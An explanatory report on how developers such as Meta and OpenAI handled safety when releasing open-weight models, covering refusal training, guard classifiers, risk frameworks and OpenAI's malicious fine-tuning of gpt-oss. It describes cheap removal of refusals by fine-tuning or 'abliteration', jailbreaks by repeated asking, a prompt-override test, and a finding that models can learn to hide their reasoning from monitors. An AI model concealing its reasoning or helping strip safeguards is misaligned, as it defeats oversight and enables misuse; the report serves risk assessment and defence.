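# Safeguards developers used when releasing open-weight AI models

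## What changes when a developer publishes a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A closed or hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through a website or programming interface, as with ChatGPT. Both kinds usually have safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Anyone who has the weights can undo that training by training the model further. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to decide which safeguards are still worth adding, and how much it needs to know about the model without them.

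A language model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts these numbers, often billions of them, to make the model better at its task. The same numbers encode what the model has learned about chemistry and its tendency to decline certain questions, so a developer who publishes the weights releases both. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish this from a full open-source release, which would also include the training data and code. Most developers of "open" models withhold those. A downloader can't rebuild such a model from scratch but can modify it freely, which is what matters for misuse.

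### Where each safeguard enters

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text. In pretraining, the model learns from that text for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular manner of answering. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter period of the same kind of training on more carefully chosen material, such as mathematics or code. Next, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which shapes how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software to make a product.

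Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes a typical process. The team collected prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, wrote safe responses, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. It then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Finally, it prefixed prompts with an instruction to be safe and responsible, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

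Other safeguards enter earlier or later, and the stage has a lot to do with what happens to them after a download.

| Stage | Safeguard that enters there | What becomes of it after download |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data for pretraining or mid-training | Data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject | The gap in knowledge remains until someone trains the knowledge in or supplies it in a prompt |
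| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Refusal training | Cheap further training removes it |
| Usually after pretraining | Tamper-resistant training, meant to keep a safeguard working through later fine-tuning | Removal takes more effort; how much more is in dispute |
| Building the product | A guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs | The downloader can leave it out |
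| Running a hosted service | Logs, account suspensions, withdrawal of the model | The developer has no such control over downloaded copies |

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A provider that hosts a model controls all access to it. It can filter prompts and answers, keep records, verify customers' identities, suspend those who break the rules, and withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but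 the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working as before.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the provider's controls as permanently lost once the weights are published. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can still delete a harmful variant. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual users, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms can also forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues point out that developers often have little means of enforcing them.

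Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, and some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to weaken safety training. The provider can at least monitor for these problems and fix them, but nobody can monitor how people use downloaded weights.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they are public. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, made use of this in August 2026 by releasing its model GLM-5.3 in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, says that vetted security partners examined the model first, a wider public then got access through a hosted service, and the full weights came last. Z.AI could still have withheld the weights after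 either of the first two stages.

People who want to misuse a downloaded model can tamper with it, which means changing its weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt) to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. They usually do this by fine-tuning, but they can also delete parts of the network or merge the model with another. "Tampering" has a second meaning in Bengio and colleagues' glossary, secret sabotage of a model during its development, which is a separate problem.

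Few people have the skill to tamper with a large model, but Tse and colleagues observe that one competent team can strip the safeguards and upload the altered version for ordinary users to download. This is already routine, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can recall released weights.

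### Why refusals come off easily

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and Casper and colleagues say developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training comes later and changes how the model responds to requests. A model that refuses to explain how a toxin works has generally kept what it learned about the toxin, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training.

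Studies of models' internals are consistent with this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites 2025 work by Du and colleagues, who found that training after the base stage changed a model's internal representation of refusal but left its representations of knowledge in place. The phrase "shallow alignment" comes from Qi and colleagues, also in 2025, who used it for safety behaviour that affects only the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer, so an attacker who gets the model past those tokens gets the rest of the answer.

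*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) proposes an explanation for why the habit of refusing is so easy to overwrite. Refusals tend to follow a formula of an apology and then a statement that the model can't help. The paper hypothesizes that a model learns this formula as a narrow special case, separate from the rest of its use of language, and so learns it quickly and loses it just as quickly in later training. As evidence, it reports that answers to harmful requests resemble one another much more closely than answers to ordinary requests do. This supports the claim that refusal is a narrow special case, but it is weaker evidence that refusal is easily lost, because a stock phrase could in principle be hard to remove.

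Studies from 2023 showed that refusals are fragile in practice. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the safety training from the largest chat version of Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, for less than $200. (LoRA is a low-cost way of fine-tuning.) The original model refused nearly all of the harmful requests in their tests. The altered one refused about 1 per cent, and its scores on two tests of general ability stayed the same or rose slightly. Lermen and colleagues also describe two other studies from that year. Yang and colleagues got similar results with smaller models. Qi and colleagues showed that a tiny set of examples was enough to undo safety training, even through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken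 it. So a hospital or law firm that adapts an open model to its own documents may weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

Meta described its safety training for Llama 2 at length, but its paper did not discuss the possibility that someone would fine-tune the model to undo that training. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to test for this before releasing weights.

Safeguards were still only a minor obstacle in 2026, when AISI tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times, without altering the model.

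### Refusal, ignorance and measured danger

The 2023 experiments showed that a model's refusals can be removed cheaply, but not that the model could then help anyone do serious harm. Lermen and colleagues described the scope for misusing the models of that time as limited. Discussions of open-weight safety often conflate aims that a developer can meet or miss separately.

Safeguards for open-weight models have three aims. The first is to keep a model refusing dangerous requests even after someone has altered it. The second is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. The third is to measure how dangerous the model is once altered, which doesn't make it safer but helps the developer decide whether to publish it. A model that refuses every dangerous question in testing may be a serious hazard a day after release if someone removes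 its refusals, while a small model with no refusals may be harmless because it lacks advanced biology knowledge. Keeping knowledge out also has limits, since a model may still be able to use the missing information when a user pastes in the relevant paper.

The developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, kept the last two aims separate from the first in their release tests. For malicious uses, including chemical and biological weapons, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests on both the normal versions and "abliterated" ones, which were edited to suppress refusal. The tests were meant to confirm that the weights lacked dangerous abilities, whether or not the model was willing to use them. A high refusal rate on the normal version could not have shown this, because it measures only the behavior of a version that an attacker will discard.

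Even careful surveys blur the distinction between how hard a model is to alter and how dangerous it is once altered. Bengio and colleagues list tamper-resistant training, data filtering and defences against jailbreaks as ways to make models resist tampering, and write that OpenAI used some of these techniques in gpt-oss. Their evidence is OpenAI's report that versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result shows how dangerous the altered model was but not how hard the model was to alter, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

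The danger of an altered model is usually described in terms of uplift or marginal risk. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools that person had before. If 20 out of 100 people without laboratory training can work out a hazardous procedure with a search engine, and 30 can do it with the model, the uplift is ten people in a hundred. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of models and information already available. If another company's open-weight model has been public for months and already enables 29 of the 100 to work out the procedure, the new release adds only about one more person. Its marginal risk is therefore small, even though its uplift over a search engine is considerable. Real estimates are much less tidy, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can add up over a series of releases.

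Developers and researchers have taken different approaches to the risks of open weights. Meta published guard models and usage rules with Llama for the people who build on it. OpenAI did a worst-case evaluation before releasing gpt-oss, in which it retrained the model to be as harmful as it could make it, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning, and measured the result. Academic researchers proposed tamper-resistant training, which is meant to keep a safeguard working after someone else fine-tunes the weights. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that anyone who removes the model's refusals can get less information on that subject from it.

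## Meta's approach: separate safety tools, usage rules and risk tests for Llama

Meta's case for releasing its Llama models rested on the idea that safety depends on the whole product, of which the model is only one part. A company building a homework helper for children needs different rules from one building a reference tool for emergency doctors. Meta can't write both sets of rules in advance, and it can't see either product once the weights are public. It therefore supplied a model that behaves reasonably by default, along with separate tools for screening inputs and outputs, and left the rest to the product's developer.

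Meta's *Llama Protections* page describes this as a system-level approach. It is more flexible than refusal training, which applies one policy to everyone, so a stricter policy also turns away people with legitimate questions. A separate classifier can be strict in one product and lenient in another, and a developer can replace it without retraining the main model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, cites this ease of customisation as a reason for putting classifiers around the model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), a policy on catastrophic risks, adds that publishing weights lets outside researchers assess a model's capabilities.

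This approach depends on the person deploying the model wanting it to be safe, because that person chooses which safety tools to install. Someone who downloads Llama to commit a crime can leave them out.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Besides the safety training described above, it ran a large red-teaming exercise, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. According to the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), Meta assembled 350 experts from various professions, who wrote attack prompts in several rounds over several months. The prompts covered subjects including human trafficking, racial discrimination and privacy violations. Such an exercise can find weaknesses that users could exploit through prompts, but it doesn't test what happens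 when a user retrains the model, as Lermen and colleagues did within months.

In 2024, Meta spread its safety work for Llama 3 over more stages. It first cleaned the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model to follow safety policies while staying as helpful as possible. It measured the results separately for different languages, long documents, tool use, and images and other media. It also red-teamed the model and built classifiers to run alongside the finished version.

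The most relevant addition for open weights was a set of uplift assessments for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that people using Llama 3 did not appear to be significantly more successful at cyberattacks than people who had the open web but no language model.

Meta's researchers also tested whether Llama 3 could hack without a person guiding it. They gave the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions control of a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use, with a vulnerable Windows server as the target. After each command, the model received the output and chose the next one. The test covered the main phases of a ransomware attack: surveying the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it, and acting on the compromised machine. Meta published the test's code, so anyone can repeat it, including on an altered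 copy of the model.

Uplift results are a better argument for publishing weights than refusal rates are. However, a result for one version of a model applies to altered versions only if refusals did not hold the model back during the test and further training on hacking or biology would not make it much more capable.

Despite the reassuring cyber result, Meta advised cloud companies that host Llama 3 to use its guard model, Llama Guard 3, to identify, log and block requests for help with cyberattacks. The advice makes sense because cloud companies control the software around the model and can see what their customers ask.

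With Llama 4, released in 2025, Meta placed more emphasis on safeguards around the model. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, lists three tools that developers "should deploy" with Llama or any other language model: Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield. Meta's demo applications include them by default, which probably does some good because many developers start from a working example. ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*, a third-party summary of the card, reports that Meta describes Llama 4 as not designed to be deployed on its own.

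### How Llama Guard and the other tools work

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained for one narrow job, sorting text into safe and unsafe. The first version, from 2023, was a fine-tuned copy of the smallest Llama 2 model. An application can use it as follows:

1. A user sends a message. Before the main model receives it, the application inserts it into a prompt for Llama Guard, along with a list of forbidden categories, called a taxonomy. One category in Llama Guard 4, for example, covers abuse of code interpreters, such as attempts to break out of the isolated environment where a program runs, according to the model card that NVIDIA (2025) hosts.
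2. Llama Guard reads the message against the list and produces a label, "safe" or "unsafe", as *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) describes.
3. If the label is "unsafe", the application can block the message, record it or send a standard reply. If it is "safe", the main model writes an answer.
4. The application can then run the same check on the answer before the user sees it.

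A developer can check only the input or only the output. Checking the input catches a bad request before the main model processes it. Checking only the output, NVIDIA explains, gives the main model a chance to handle the request properly. For a question about overdoses, for example, a careful answer is more useful than a blocked message.

A developer can rewrite the categories without training a new classifier, because they are part of the prompt. A bank could add a rule against personalised investment advice, and a medical service could relax a rule about drugs. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which summarises the original work by Inan and colleagues, reports that Llama Guard matched or exceeded commercial moderation services.

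Using Llama Guard means running a second model alongside the main one. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, handles images as well as text, and fits on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page. The added expense is modest for a company already running a much larger model but noticeable for a hobbyist.

Prompt Guard scans for text that tries to override a model's instructions, whether it comes from the user or from a web page or email that the model reads during a task. In Meta's documentation, a harmless example scores 0.001, and one that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. Prompt Guard can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Code Shield checks model-written code for security flaws. Both tools mainly protect a product and its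 users against outsiders and mistakes.

Other developers publish guard models too. Google's ShieldGemma is a family of classifiers built on its open-weight Gemma models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy the developer has written and reasons about whether text breaks it.

### When the attacker runs the model

Suppose a bank uses Llama in a chatbot, and a customer tries to make it write malware. The bank's software sends every message through Llama Guard, which the customer can't switch off. He can try to fool it, but the bank has a record of his attempts and can close his account. If he downloads Llama to his own computer instead, he can run it without Llama Guard, Prompt Guard or Code Shield. Of Meta's protections against harmful requests, only the safety training comes with the weights, and he can remove it cheaply.

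Guard models on hosted copies may still protect indirectly by pushing attackers towards running the model themselves, which takes hardware and some skill. This protection weakens as models become easier to run, and Meta and others have worked to make theirs easier.

Meta's usage rules have a similar limit. Meta released Llama under its own licence with an acceptable use policy that prohibits uses such as developing weapons. A company with customers and a legal department has good reason to comply, and the policy gives Meta grounds to object if a business openly builds something forbidden. But an anonymous downloader already planning a serious crime has little reason to care about breaching the licence.

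Meta also has to know about a violation before it can enforce its rules. When people run downloaded copies, Meta would usually have to learn of misuse from a public product, a research paper or a police investigation. In its 2025 framework, Meta listed better ways to monitor open models after release as one of the subjects that needed more research.

### Thresholds for withholding a model

The tools and the licence apply to models that Meta has already decided to publish. The Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered the decision of whether to publish a model. Meta wrote it after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. It applied to Meta's most advanced future models and dealt with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons.

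Meta began by listing catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, then wrote threat scenarios that could lead to them. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills learns enough to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta would first test whether a model had the abilities a scenario required. If it did, Meta would run more detailed tests, which could include uplift studies, and assign the model to a risk level.

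In April 2026 Meta replaced the document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed both the levels and what follows from them.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk: develop only with mitigations |
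| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only if mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift: release | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy |

Meta set a demanding standard by defining "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Under a literal reading, if two companies each had a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, neither would qualify, because the novice could use the other. This gap mattered more for the decision to stop development than for the decision to release a model, since significant uplift was enough to block a release.

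Meta set no numerical threshold for significant uplift. It wrote that evaluation science was not robust enough for definitive quantitative measures, so experts would assess the evidence and senior managers would approve the result. That was a fair description of the science in early 2025, but without a threshold, outsiders had little to check a decision against.

The new standard, "substantially contribute", means that the model is a material factor in the outcome. A model can meet it even if other models could do the same, so it should cover more models than the old standard. The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is a smaller loosening than it appears, because in 2025 Meta already planned to apply mitigations to a high-risk model to bring its risk down to moderate.

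### Testing for attackers who retrain the model

The two versions also differ in how Meta prepares a model for testing. In the 2025 framework, Meta planned to account for the tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out a task in steps) that an attacker might add. It could also consider the attacker's budget and access to laboratories. The framework's instructions for preparing the model did not mention training it further.

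Meta's 2026 framework added provisions on further training. When assessing safeguards for an open-weight release, Meta assumes that an attacker can change the model's behaviour through continued training. When assessing capabilities, it may fine-tune the model to stop refusing or train it on relevant tasks. If it is considering publishing the weights, it commits to training the model in the dangerous subject itself to estimate the most it could do. OpenAI had already done something similar with gpt-oss.

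The new framework also has some numerical thresholds. For cybersecurity, Meta starts with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. A model gets ten independent attempts at each simple challenge. If its success rate is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the model's risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. A model would then count as high risk if, for example, it broke through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert. For an open-weight release, Meta runs these tests on fine-tuned versions too.

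This is a much better test of what an attacker could get from the weights, but it is unclear what Meta could do with a model that failed. For cybersecurity, the mitigations Meta lists include classifiers on conversations, limits on how fast customers can send requests, identity checks, abuse monitoring and logs, all of which work only on a hosted service.

For chemical and biological risks, Meta relies heavily on refusals. One of its example criteria is that a model refuses or responds safely to at least 80 per cent of the questions in BioTIER, a set relevant to biological weapons. The required share falls to 40 per cent when testers use a typical range of attacks. These thresholds may be reasonable for a hosted model with other defences, but they are of little use for judging open weights unless Meta also measures refusals after fine-tuning.

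Meta requires safeguards to withstand the attackers that are realistic for the type of release. For open weights, those attackers can retrain the model. If Meta applies this rule strictly, it can't use ordinary refusal training to lower an open-weight model from high to moderate risk. It would need a safeguard that survives retraining or a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Otherwise it would have to keep the weights private, which is close to the old "do not release" rule.

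### After Llama: the Muse models

Meta became more selective about publishing weights after Llama 4. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He cited the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The first model from Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, Muse Spark, was closed. When it came out in April 2026, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own service. That judgement doesn't automatically apply to releasing the weights publicly. Under its 2026 framework,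 Meta has to update a model's safety report if the model moves from closed deployment to open release and the change materially alters the risk.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own machines. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Unlike the Llama licence, this standard open-source licence does not itself restrict what people use the model for. On the same day, Meta promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

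The reasons it gave were partly political. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from that August, Zuckerberg argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions and called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". On this view, giving many people capable AI protects them because no single group can dominate the others. The argument is stronger for abuse of power by governments or companies than for a small group that wants to spread a disease, since other people's access to the same model doesn't necessarily help them stop it.

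When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would later release the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the release as giving people the freedom to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home. The model runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, which is convenient for a business with confidential documents but also lets an attacker run it privately without a data centre. Meta released it under a new Muse Model License, with limited commercial terms that let many developers use it for free.

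Meta said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights bring their own safety considerations. It reported strong safeguards across the risks it measured and said the model met its framework's thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention tests on fine-tuned copies, though the framework calls for them. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would follow.

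Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

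## OpenAI's approach: train the most harmful version of gpt-oss and measure it

OpenAI ran its worst-case evaluation in the summer of 2025, before Meta committed to a similar one. It trained gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, both released on 5 August 2025, to refuse harmful requests, but it expected people to undo that training. Its researchers therefore removed the refusals from a private copy of the larger model, then trained the copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They called this process malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

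Wallace, Watkins and colleagues argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the decision to release a model should rest on what it can do without its refusals, since attackers can remove them. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company had already argued in a submission to the US government that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model, including fine-tuning.

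This approach appeals to developers because it doesn't require refusals that attackers can't remove. If the most harmful version a developer can build isn't dangerous enough to matter, it matters little that attackers can build it too. The argument fails if attackers can build something much worse than the developer did, or if the developer sets the threshold for "dangerous enough" too high.

### The "High" threshold

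OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Meta's policy on catastrophic risks. The framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity abilities, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). A model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route. In biology, that means meaningfully helping novices create a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues worried most about skilled attackers who use AI to automate their work and so operate on a much larger scale. The level above High is "Critical".

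A High rating doesn't stop OpenAI from offering a hosted model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss, treated its reasoning version as High in biology as a precaution, and switched on extra safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. For gpt-oss, a High rating would probably have kept OpenAI from releasing the weights.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI body, reviewed the MFT results. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training systems. OpenAI says it bases such decisions on test scores together with threat models, available safeguards and other evidence.

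### The refusal training gpt-oss received

OpenAI gave gpt-oss much the same safety training as its hosted models. The main technique was deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model a set of written safety rules and trains it to think them through before answering. OpenAI also trained the model to rank instructions by authority, so if a company running gpt-oss sets rules in a system message, the model should follow them even when a user asks it not to. Earlier, OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data.

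The released version of gpt-oss-120b usually avoided unsafe answers. On OpenAI's older set of disallowed requests, it did so at least 96 per cent of the time in every category. On a newer set with longer and more realistic conversations, its scores ranged from 69 per cent, on non-violent crime, to 97 per cent. Against known jailbreaks, it scored about 98 per cent or higher.

gpt-oss was worse at following a deployer's rules. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. It resisted 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI said in its release announcement that gpt-oss offered developers the same safety standards as its recent proprietary models. That is fair for refusals, but it overstates how well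 gpt-oss resists this kind of attack.

OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to keep its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, free of objectionable content. OpenAI's earlier research had found that models trained to do so could learn to hide their thinking and misbehave anyway. Without that training, the reasoning is more useful for monitoring the model, but OpenAI warned developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

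### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but was far more capable than the one Lermen and colleagues simulated for under $200 in 2023. This assumption is sensible even though the biology threshold concerns novices, because one skilled team can retrain a model and give it to people with no skill.

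This attacker may be able to afford the computing needed to build a model alone. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is also a seven-figure sum. Expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts are probably bigger obstacles.

The team started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The work had two parts:

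1. **Anti-refusal training.** The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks.
2. **Training in a dangerous subject.** The team made separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version practised answering questions while searching the web. Its material included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early tests had shown that this was where the model lagged furthest behind human experts. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in an isolated computer environment with common security tools.

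The hacking version had web access, so it could have looked up solutions to many public challenges. The team blocked sites that carried solutions and found no cases of the model cheating through its browser. The team also kept the hardest challenges, those at professional level, out of the training set to use as a test.

For comparison, OpenAI used o3, a hosted reasoning model that it had already judged to be below High. In biology it tested a version of o3 without refusals. It also tested three leading open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

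### Biology: close to o3, and short of experts at the bench

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people usually learn through laboratory work or from others in the field. Another requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model gets a published laboratory procedure containing an error, along with the failed result, and must say how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not available online, so a model can't have memorised them.

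Papernotes' summary of the OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, transcribes the scores from the paper's main biology chart. The table gives them as percentages, with the expert baselines OpenAI published.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Full MFT, with browsing | o3 without refusals, with browsing | Best other open model, no browsing | Expert baseline |
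|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

These figures match the paper's description of the results with one exception. Wallace and colleagues write that the retrained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but o3 is about one point ahead in the transcribed scores. The model card also ranks o3 first on that test. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

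The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. With refusals removed, it scored 62.5 per cent, about three times the expert baseline. Removing refusals made little difference on the other three tests, because their questions are harmless in themselves and the released model already answered them.

The extra biology training, the expensive part of the procedure, added surprisingly little. Papernotes also lists results for a version with refusals removed and web browsing added but no extra biology training. Full MFT scored less than one point higher than that version on tacit knowledge and less than five points higher on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and browsing. This is reassuring about how capable an attacker could make the model, since a large further effort by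 OpenAI's specialists barely improved it. It also means that an attacker with a small budget could get most of the capability that one with millions of dollars would get.

Biology came closer to the High threshold than hacking did because the model had already learned a lot of relevant biology. However, it was poor at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. Even the fully retrained model scored only 28 per cent on ProtocolQA, about half the expert baseline, despite training aimed at this weakness. OpenAI also noted that gpt-oss can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

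A lot therefore depended on the troubleshooting tests. OpenAI argued, roughly, that the worst version of gpt-oss was no better than o3, and that o3 was below High. But o3 was not far below High. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had beaten expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. Whether a model beats a baseline can also depend on which experts the developer chooses. On tacit knowledge, no model reached 80 per cent, the experts' score when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question, but every model passed 63 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

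SecureBio, an outside non-profit that works on biological risks, also ran the retrained model through four further knowledge tests. On average, the model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In longer design tasks and manual probing, SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models without substantially advancing them, since at least one existing open model came close to matching it on most tests. OpenAI had not retrained those other models or given them the same tools, so it probably underestimated how harmful they could be made.

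### Hacking: little to unlock

MFT barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. On the professional capture-the-flag challenges, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the released version was within the margin of error. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts.

OpenAI also used five simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A model has to find its way around the network, exploit several weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. One range imitates an online shop, where the model must break in through the website and then move between machines. None of the models completed any range without hints. Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could solve all five, and they considered the ranges simpler than a real company's network.

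Anti-refusal training and browsing, the two steps that helped most in biology, did little or nothing to improve results in the cyber tests. The released model never refused a task in these tests, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. After training, the model didn't try to search the web in 74 per cent of cases, and what it found helped in only 4 per cent.

Most of the model's failures were general mistakes unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks of this sort, and a few hundred hacking exercises didn't fix the weaknesses that remained after that training.

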